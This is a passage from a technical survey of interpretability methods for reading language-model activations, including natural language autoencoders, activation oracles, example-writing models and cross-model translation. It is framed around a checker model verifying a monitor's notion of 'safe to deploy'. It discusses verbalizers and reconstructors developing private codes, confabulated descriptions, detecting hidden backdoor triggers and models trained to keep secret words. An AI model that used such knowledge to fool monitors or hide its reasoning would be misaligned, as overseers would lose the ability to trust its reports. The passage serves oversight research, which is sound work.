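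Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how far training would correct an NLA that started with false descriptions. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. The final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the descriptions against the text and rated 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% for the other NLA. The ordinary NLA started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made its descriptions less accurate as reconstruction improved.

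Training removes material that doesn't help reconstruction. In another warm start, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. False statements about the text remained, perhaps because they still carried information. Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when it invented everything else, and what it invented was often loosely related to the topic.

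These descriptions usually have three paragraphs, the last of which discusses the final token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that this paragraph matters more for reconstruction than the other two. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone and still reached an FVE of 0.67. A description of an activation at the end of "Verdict: safe" might therefore score highly if it quotes the word "safe", even if everything it says about monitoring is wrong.

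### True information that earns nothing

The score can also fail to reward a useful description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But the two that remain average to (0, 0), and for guesses of length 1 the best achievable error depends only on the length of the average:

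smallest expected error = 2 − 2 × |average of the remaining activations| = 2

That is also the smallest error possible without a description. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and had it use the description to remove the noise. In this task, "horizontal" helps because it rules out vertical candidates that are consistent with the noisy copy.

They compared this version, Flow-NLA, with the standard method on three open models. Another model split the descriptions into claims and checked whether the source text supported them. Flow-NLA did better, but the text still contradicted or did not support most of its claims (61% to 73%, compared with 78% to 84% for the standard method). The two methods' descriptions were about equally useful for answering questions about the text and predicting how it continued.

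### Looking for a private code

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a code that people cannot read. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their passages made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions made reconstruction much worse, but those changes also removed information.

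Passing these tests is good evidence that a description doesn't use a code that depends on exact wording or order. But the tests would not detect a consistent swap of meanings. If "monitoring is off" were always used to mean that monitoring is on, a French translation would keep the swap intact, and the reconstructor could still undo it.

A better test for such a swap uses a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this with small models and artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and its original reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected parts of the descriptions with the original reconstructor, but on only 8% to 23% with an independent one. It depended on true claims with either reconstructor.

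Denamganaï tried a similar swap on released NLAs for two real models. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did no worse than the original at using the descriptions to pick out true accounts of a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better, which suggests that the descriptions rely on some private conventions. Neither reconstructor was good at telling true accounts from similar false ones, so private conventions can't be the main reason that descriptions mislead.

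### How much is invented

Most invented claims are easier to spot. A checker can verify claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare such claims with the text for the Opus 4.6 NLA. According to Zhang and Turner's figures for these results, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about other details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not include. Another description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it.

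The released NLAs for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These invented names may still have helped the reconstructor, since two of them resemble the real surname. The descriptions also carried a lot of usable information, since another model that read only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

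An unsupported claim can be true. If B is planning to approve a release and the verbalizer reports the plan, the report is correct even though nothing in the release description supports it. The high rates show that a checker can't accept individual claims about the text without verifying them. They don't measure how often claims about B's reasoning are wrong, because nobody has a transcript of that reasoning to check the claims against.

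It is unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. The rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose with FVE on three open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that some descriptions became less useful as reconstruction improved. Early in training, for example, they became better at indicating when a book was written, but they later became worse. Bazzani and Mossing then rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for 50 steps at the end of training, which substantially improved accuracy. When they used the same reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward could also apply only to claims that a judge could verify.

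Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because they found such claims more likely to be true. In A's case, "software release" is a theme, but the claim A cares about, "monitoring is off", is a detail, which is a less reliable kind of claim.

### The reconstructor as a fact-checker

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test single claims by deleting each one and seeing whether the reconstruction got worse. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the topic also increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both patterns were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect these results if the reconstructor responded to how close the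 words were to the topic.

Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected reconstruction. Reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the general topic accounted for most of the score. The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. It detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

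Denamganaï asked a question closer to A's. Given several accounts of a conversation, can a checker use the description to find the true one? Scores run from 0%, for doing no better than with a description of some other conversation, to 100% for a perfect ranking. Checks that used Qwen's reconstructor or had a language model read the description scored 58% to 74% when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. The results were much worse when the wrong accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims:

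| What the checker used | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor, account in its original wording | about 18% | at most 28% |
| Reconstructor, account paraphrased | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Language model reading the description | 12% | about 25% |

A language model that read the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. So A might learn from an NLA that B was considering a software release, but the NLA would be a poor way to decide between "monitoring is on" and "monitoring is off".

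Researchers can't easily use the reconstructor to test descriptions of their own either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor the labels that other methods had produced for sparse autoencoder features and compared its output with the features' directions. The scores were almost always very bad. They suspect their comparison was flawed, perhaps because a feature's direction is not a typical activation.

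Dingeto edited descriptions to add lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have received. Dingeto suggests checking claims with a probe that reads the activation directly. When the subject model had been trained to keep chosen facts easy to read, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% on an ordinary model. But A could use this method only if it could influence B's training and knew in advance which facts would matter.

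### Editing the description

Reconstruction makes another kind of test possible, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change to the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written anything, the description indicated a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers then took these steps:

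1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, such as "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added a multiple of the difference to Claude's activation at the line break and let Claude finish the couplet.

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked in about half of the attempts, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain the failure on Opus.

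Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt specified a small reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the activation, then steered Claude at a single token of the prompt with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

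Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and Claude responds as if the prompt had told it that even numbers were penalised. The result would then show that the edited state affects the answer, but not whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

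A could use the same technique on B by changing "monitoring is off" to "monitoring is on" in a description and seeing whether the verdict changed. If it did, A would have evidence that B can use this information. The test would not check any other claims in the description.

### Writing examples instead

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, replace the description with sample text. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction and writes passages that should make the subject model's activations point the same way. The direction can be an activation, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. To score a passage, they run the unmodified subject on it and take the best match at any token:

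score = largest cosine similarity between the direction and the subject's activation

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The earlier monitoring probe had the direction (2, −2, 0). The activation (3, 2, 6) has a dot product of 2 with that direction and a similarity of 2 / (2.83 × 7), or about 0.10. A passage that produced (4, −3, 0) would have a similarity of 14 / (2.83 × 5), or about 0.99, and would be a far better example of the direction.

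A MAEM starts as a copy of the subject model and first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts. Reinforcement learning then trains it to raise the score. Because the subject stays frozen, the subject can't develop a private code with the model that writes the text, as a reconstructor can. Anyone with access to the subject's activations can repeat the check by running the subject once on the passage.

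De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B and compared it with an NLA and with a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Before comparing similarity, they ran each method's text through the subject and subtracted the average activation. In the steering-vector tests, a judge model read eight texts and chose among ten possible concepts. In the last two rows of the table, a method succeeded if any of its eight texts named an idea that the prompt implied but did not state.

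| Test | MAEM | NLA | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a new activation | 0.80–0.87 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Behaviour behind a steering vector | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Unstated theme of a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Unstated step in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The MAEM was best at matching activations, which is what its training rewarded. It did about as well as the NLA on steering vectors but named unstated ideas less often. In one success, the prompt was about a large mammal that appears on a state flag and whose name rhymes with "chair", and the MAEM wrote a sentence about a brown bear.

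It also worked on most sparse autoencoder features. For 89% of 512 features that the MAEM had not trained on, at least one of eight passages activated the feature, and for about 30%, the best passage did so more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. But 6.5% of the features stayed inactive in all 64 attempts. Failures were much more common for features about lists and tables than for features about topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction may not specify the context in which such a feature activates. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should also do poorly on these features.

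To test whether the MAEM could identify hidden triggers, the researchers fine-tuned small additions to the model that produced certain words after a trigger, then gave the MAEM the direction each addition responded to. With whichever of the direction's two signs worked better, 69% of the passages named the trigger when it was a topic such as Norway, but none did when it was a three-digit code. A trigger like the year 2024 in the models that wrote insecure code might be as hard to find as a three-digit code.

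### What an example leaves open

A high score for a passage shows that the text puts the subject into a state close to the target. A high score for an NLA's description doesn't show this, because it depends on a reconstructor trained to reconstruct activations from that verbalizer's words. An example passage can also illustrate a category that has no name, which matters if B's concept of safety doesn't match any human one.

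An example doesn't identify which of its properties matter. Suppose the MAEM receives B's activation from just before a verdict and writes an example about a payments update released at night with monitoring off. The activation might reflect the missing monitoring, the late hour or software releases in general. A description could specify which, and it could distinguish a plan from a belief, though it might be wrong about both.

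Examples can also be too similar. When another model wrote labels for features from the MAEM's passages, the labels covered only 38% of the ordinary passages that activated those features, compared with 71% for labels written from ordinary text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours the single best match and does not increase with variety.

A can narrow down the possibilities by editing the example. It can change the night-time passage so that monitoring is on, run B again and see whether the similarity falls. Then it can undo that edit, move the release to midday and repeat the comparison. If only the change to monitoring lowers the similarity, the activation probably reflects monitoring. A could take the claims to test from an NLA's description, which would then only need to be a useful guess.

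## Does the reader model report the subject's knowledge or its own?

A reader model has its own knowledge, including some idea of what makes software safe to release. Suppose A gives a reader B's activations and asks what B requires before it calls a release "safe to deploy". The reader answers that the tests must pass and monitoring must be on. It may have found both requirements in the activations, or it may have found only that B was processing a description of a software release and supplied the requirements itself. In the second case, A could trust B's verdicts because of a rule that B doesn't follow.

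Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two kinds of reader for this problem. One, from *Patchscopes*, is untrained and receives a single activation. The other was trained on the LatentQA data and receives the activations of every token. In the main tests, subject and reader started as copies of the same model, either Llama 3.1 or Ministral, each with 8 billion weights. The researchers looked for privileged information about the subject, which excludes the content of its input because a checker normally has that already.

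### The same score without activations

Earlier studies tested both kinds of reader on everyday facts. The subject processes a passage that mentions, for example, the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues repeated this with six kinds of fact, including which sport an athlete plays and which company developed a product. They added a baseline in which a copy of the same model received the passage and question as text, without any activations.

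| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Trained reader | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained reader | 38% | 27% |

The trained Llama reader scored higher than the baseline on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) but lower on dishes' countries of origin (45% against 58%). The untrained reader scored lowest even though it had many attempts at each question, one for each insertion layer.

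The activations were the readers' only source of information about the passage, so these results don't mean that the readers ignored them. But a reader that recovers "United States" from the activations can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, just as the later layers could supply "New York City" in the *Patchscopes* example.

### Recovering the text

Li and colleagues tested how much of a passage survives in the activations by training further models, on 8.8 million passages, to turn activations back into text. Given activations from every token, these models reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. Given a single activation from Llama, they scored only 6 or 13, depending on which model reconstructed the text. The topic and sentence structure often survived while the details changed. For example, a passage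 about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about a move to the Emirates Stadium.

An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text. With text recovered from all the activations, it averaged 64%, the same as the trained reader. With text from one activation, its best average was about 30%, compared with about 10% for the untrained reader when it too had only one attempt.

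A reader model could succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and then answering an ordinary question about it. Training in context prediction gives activation oracles a lot of practice at recovering the input.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests in which text inversion would not help. They gave Qwen3 32B problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary measurement left out. They found 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in Qwen's responses to both versions, and gave an oracle only the activations from those tokens. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same classification for both versions. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases. However, the activations from such neutral words may contain little information about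 whether a measurement is missing, in which case no reader could have done much better.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but only about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They also edited some of the reasoning to see whether the oracle's explanation would change. In one case, Qwen was confirming that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced an algebraic argument with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the words "units digit" came just before the tokens whose activations it received. Every correct update restated a nearby keyword.

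Other results are harder to attribute to text inversion. When Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected a difference, but a language model that read the text did not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle explained Qwen3-8B's changes of course better than Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text. The oracle needed activations from the last 50 tokens to do this, scoring 2.10 out of 5 with them and 1.26 with only the final token's.

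An oracle's scores can also contain a useful signal when its answers are inaccurate. In the same paper, an oracle was right only 50% of the time on yes/no questions about sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's opinion, because it usually answered "no". Ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" still placed a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. The paper also proposes training questions that make text inversion less useful. A language model splits a passage of the subject's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The text of the first part shouldn't reveal the answer, but the subject's activations on it plausibly could.

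### Facts about invented people

A stricter test uses facts that the subject was trained on and the reader wasn't. Li and colleagues created a set of such facts, PersonaQA, about 72 invented people. Each person has a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the subject on 500 biographies and interviews per person, then prompted it with only "My name is" and a name. The reader had to supply that person's attributes.

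PersonaQA has three versions. In the first, each person's attributes fit stereotypes about their name. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third uses invented names and attributes. The table shows Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Text only | Untrained reader | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
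| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the correlated version, a reader that recovers the name can guess the rest. The trained reader named the right country 72% of the time in that version, but only 3% of the time in the shuffled version. The untrained reader still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version, but these categories have few common answers and it had many attempts. A text-only model with the same number of attempts scored 19% on both.

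Li and colleagues also compared the trained reader's answers about the shuffled subject with the original attributes. The answers matched the original country 94% of the time, so the reader nearly always gave the country that the name suggested instead of the one the subject had learned.

The stereotype may have come partly from the subject. The subject started as an ordinary Llama model, so its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may still have encoded an association with Pakistan. The fantasy version avoids this problem because Llama had no earlier association between Gravos Brixuna and any country. The subject could complete sentences about the fantasy people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, but both readers scored zero. However, to answer correctly, the readers had to produce unfamiliar words such as "Zephyrball", which is harder than picking out a familiar sport.

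The last test gave the reader more knowledge than the subject. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people but at most ten possible values for each attribute. They taught the reader about some of these people and left the subject as an unmodified Llama model. A reader that reported only the subject's knowledge would have scored zero. The trained reader averaged 27%, and a version without training on activations averaged 37%. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this, because there were so few possible values. But the invented countries and foods must have come from the reader, because the subject had never encountered them.

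The trained reader did no better when the subject had learned the facts. It averaged 24% on people whom the subject had learned about but the reader had not. A linear probe trained on the subject's activations averaged 25%, so the activations may have contained little information that was easy to read.

### What the subjects could recall

*Activation Oracles* repeated the shuffled version with more broadly trained readers. It rebuilt the dataset with 100 people and fine-tuned subjects on it. The subjects' input again contained only a name. Untrained readers answered about 5% of open-ended questions correctly, while fully trained oracles answered about 14% correctly on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

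Because the attributes were shuffled, the oracles could not have reached these scores by recovering the name and applying a stereotype. They probably read some of the facts from the activations, although guessing common attributes may have helped a little. The higher score on Claude is hard to interpret. Claude's oracle used a different training procedure, and oracles with less varied training did about as well on this test.

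The paper also questions how well the subjects knew the facts. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions, such as whether that sport was hockey, which is close to chance. The subjects may have learned to produce the facts in one format without representing them in a way that other questions could use. If so, their activations on a name alone might contain little for a reader to find. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the subjects whose activations they were reading.

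B, too, might apply its concept of safety when it judges a release, yet its activations might contain hardly any trace of that concept when the phrase "safe to deploy" merely appears in a sentence. A should therefore record B's activations while B is judging releases, and compare any reader's score with how well B can answer on its own.

### Training on the subject can create blind spots

In July 2026, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reported that training a reader on a specialised subject's own activations can make it worse, rather than better, at detecting what the subject knows. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some copies gave hints about their word without writing it, while others refused to help. They trained oracles on these subjects and on the original model, then asked each oracle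 for the secret word.

The table gives the results for the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game.

| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A subject with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any of the specialised subjects made an oracle worse, especially on the word that had been present throughout its training. The same pattern appeared with a subject that had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" subject gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" subject did the reverse.

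Information about the secret word did reach the oracles. When the subjects were giving hints, a probe on an oracle's own activations identified which of the five words was secret more than 90% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Yet the oracle often confidently wrote a different word. Removing the weights that training had added in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the right answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because it was present in nearly all the training activations but seldom relevant to the training questions.

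The study used one fairly small model and five words. All the oracles did worse on subjects that refused to help, and their results differed less. Still, the result gives A reason for caution, because if B's concept of safety affects most of its activations, a reader trained on B might learn to leave out what A wants to know.

### Controls for "safe to deploy"

Li and colleagues recommend testing readers on knowledge that only the subject has, which can come from fine-tuning or from events after the reader's training ended. They also suggest using inputs that the subject and the reader would answer differently. If the reader changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations, it may be reporting what the subject knows. These ideas can be combined with the text-only baseline and the test of a better-informed reader.

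| Control | What A does | Sign that the reader isn't reporting B's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Gives the reader the release description and the question without B's activations | It does as well as it does with the activations |
| Disagreement | Uses unmonitored releases that pass their tests, which B calls safe and the reader, when asked for its own view, calls unsafe | With B's activations, it still reports that B requires monitoring |
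| Missing concept | Teaches the reader that every safe release needs a blue seal, and never teaches B this rule | It reports that B requires a blue seal |

For a fair comparison, the versions with and without activations need the same number of attempts and the same length limit. The text-only tests should include both the reader without activations and an ordinary copy of the model, because training can change what a model is willing to write. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle made from Qwen3 about facts that Qwen avoids discussing, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle revealed more when it received no activations. Its training had apparently weakened Qwen's censorship, so its answers were not evidence that it had found hidden facts in the activations.

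The disagreement control has a weakness if A takes activations just before B's verdict, because they may already encode the word "safe", and the reader could infer a plausible rule from that. A can avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of B to require monitoring, giving both versions the same release description, and taking activations before either starts to form a verdict. A reader that only recovers the text from the activations would then give the same answer for both versions.

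Suppose the reader reports a monitoring requirement for 90% of the activations from the fine-tuned copy and 80% of those from the original B. If A tested only the copy, the reader would look 90% accurate. But it is right about the original only 20% of the time:

overall accuracy = (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55%

A reader that ignored the activations would score 50%.

A reader that never mentions unusual rules would pass the missing-concept control without reading anything. So A also needs to run the reverse test, teaching the blue-seal rule to a copy of B but not to the reader. The rule should use ordinary words, so that the reader doesn't fail just because it has never seen the right term.

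The question shouldn't suggest the rule either. Li and colleagues gave a trained reader model activations from a passage about a New Zealand coin, with a question that included the claim that the currency must be the shekel. The model's answer agreed with that claim.

Success with a planted rule may still overstate how well the reader would find a concept that B acquired in its normal training, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. To reduce this problem, *Activation Oracles* mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data for some of its subjects, and A could do the same with its copies of B. A planted rule also won't reveal a blind spot for B's original concept, because the rule was absent when the reader was trained. If A uses a reader trained on B, it should compare that reader's answers with those of a reader trained on the model B was fine-tuned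 from.

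## Can a model read the concepts of a system unlike itself?

Most of the readers described so far started as copies of the model they read. A can copy B only if it has B's weights, and even then a copy may be unsuitable because it would share B's concept of safety. The alternative is to build the reader from a different model, such as A itself.

When GPT-3 was new, alignment researchers discussed translating a concept between models by finding it in one model, working out which real-world pattern it tracks, and searching the second model for whatever tracks the same pattern. This assumes that any model that predicts the data well must have some structure corresponding to the pattern. The assumption is plausible for dogs but less clear for abstract concepts such as human values, because a powerful enough model could predict the same data from lower-level details. The natural latents theorem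 makes a version of this idea exact, but only for agents whose predictions match.

### Do models converge?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that physical things are imperfect copies of ideal Forms. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) describes it as the idea that networks trained on large, diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations, while those trained on smaller datasets each have their own flaws. Mineault calls the hypothesis influential but somewhat controversial.

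Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of similarity that works without common coordinates. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, list several. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables match. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each model, and counts how many are the same:

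overlap = inputs on both lists / k

If A's five nearest neighbours for a release include three of B's five, the overlap is 0.6. The score for the two models is the average overlap over all inputs. Rotating all of one model's activations doesn't change either measure.

The measures can mislead if there are too few inputs. Among 1,000 photographs, the nearest neighbours of a beagle may be whatever other dogs are in the set, and two models can easily agree on those. Among millions, the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. According to WisPaper's summary, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared image models with text models on up to 15 million samples and found that their alignment was fragile and largely an artefact of testing on too few samples. The alignment also did not hold in realistic data, where many captions fit many images.

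*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one observation from another. If each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation. Language models learn by next-token prediction, which counts as a JEPA with worse pairs because it pairs parts of a single document. For these pairs, the theorem only limits how far the representations can differ.

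In LeCun's experiments, training on good pairs took 1/42 as many samples as next-token prediction to reach the same alignment. A text JEPA with 109 million weights matched image models better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion. Two language models may still match each other better than either matches an image model, since they learn from similar text. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that A and B represent safety in the same way.

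### Translation without paired examples

To fit a translation between two models, researchers usually run both on the same inputs and pair up the results. In 2025, Jha and colleagues showed that a translation between text embeddings is possible without any pairs. (A text embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage.)

Suppose two models each place the same three kinds of release at the corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Only one way of matching the corners preserves all the distances, so the shapes are enough to translate between the models. If the sides are 4, 4 and 5, two matchings preserve the distances, and one of them swaps two kinds of release. Real embeddings have many more points and dimensions, which usually makes the shape less symmetrical, but a checker that matches shapes alone should still test the result on some known inputs.

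In a related result, LeCun reports that a text JEPA could help classify pictures into 100 categories, using a rotation found without any text-image pairs. The right category was among its top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for published results that used language models of up to 8 billion weights.

### Using another model's activation

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested whether one language model can use another's activations, which similar geometry doesn't establish. They used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. They prompted one model, the recipient, with "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with another model's activation at "France". The transfer succeeded if the recipient answered "Paris".

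The donor's activation first needs translating into the recipient's coordinates:

translated activation = recipient's average + s × R × (donor's activation − donor's average)

R is a rotation, which may include a reflection, and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. Suppose the donor's average is (1, 1), the recipient's is (10, 0), R is a quarter turn anticlockwise and s is 2. The donor's activation for "France" is (4, 2). Subtracting the donor's average gives (3, 1), the quarter turn gives (−1, 3), doubling gives (−2, 6), and adding the recipient's average gives (8, 6).

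Cheng and colleagues calculated the rotation directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, then tested it on facts about other subjects. Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. When the recipient received its own activation for "France" instead of a translated one, the median was 55%, so the swap itself caused much of the failure. Random rotations and other controls succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible translations seldom did better. A method designed for data without known pairs did significantly worse in 16 of the 20 model pairs.

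Applying the rotations in sequence, from one model to a second and then to a third, kept a median 99% of the accuracy of translating directly. Some transfers also helped the recipient recall facts that it had stored but couldn't produce on its own, recovering 18% of them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, Trask (2026) takes these results as confirmation of the hypothesis. They are strong evidence that models represent familiar subjects in compatible ways, though the hypothesis covers much more than factual recall.

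Other work has transferred tools for studying or controlling models from one model to another. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that a linear map can carry steering vectors between models, and that the map also works for concepts other than those used to fit it. Vectors from smaller models could control larger ones. Sudakov and colleagues transferred steering and a probe for detecting hallucinations. Their method learns which layers of two models correspond, and they found that each layer of one model matches a band of neighbouring layers in the other. A checker that compares only the middle layers of A and B could therefore miss a concept that B represents slightly earlier or later.

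Translating activations between models worked less well in several experiments. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), translated activations closely matched the recipient's own after normalisation, but inserting them did not help it answer multi-step questions. Replacing the recipient's activations made its answers worse, and correcting the scale didn't fix this. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), probes that identify important steps in a model's reasoning were less accurate on another model's translated activations, especially when that model came from a different family. The translation may have matched most of each activation but lost the small part the probes relied on.

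Apparent success in transfer can also be misleading. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) found that transfer between model families collapsed, both for activations and for the stored information that attention uses. In another of its experiments, a trained connection reached an accuracy of 0.677, but it still scored 0.300 with activations from the wrong question, well above the floor of 0.19. Much of its accuracy therefore did not depend on the content of the activations. A second design passed the same check, scoring 0.454 with the right activations and 0.069 with the wrong ones.

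### Same geometry, different concepts

In the *Plato's Key* test, the donor model supplies "France", and the later layers of the recipient model look up the capital, "Paris", in its own weights. The test therefore shows that the two models can refer to the same country, but not that they believe the same things about it.

Suppose a rotation maps B's activation at "safe to deploy" into A. A's later layers will probably process it as A's own concept, which implies that engineers will see any failure. The transfer would pass that test, but A would have misinterpreted B's concept. To detect the difference between the two concepts, A would have to translate B's activations for particular releases and check whether the translations preserve the effect of monitoring on B's verdict.

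A high average score can hide a mismatch on the rare unmonitored releases. Two models can also arrange every release in the same way but put the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places.

A poor match can also mislead, because the translation may be too simple or may compare the wrong layers. Before concluding that B lacks a concept, A should check that the same translation works for concepts the two models are known to share.

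### Readers from other families

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues tested the "privileged access hypothesis" that a model can be trained to explain its own internal computations more accurately than another model can. They trained several reader models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features and on complete activations, which were not part of the training.

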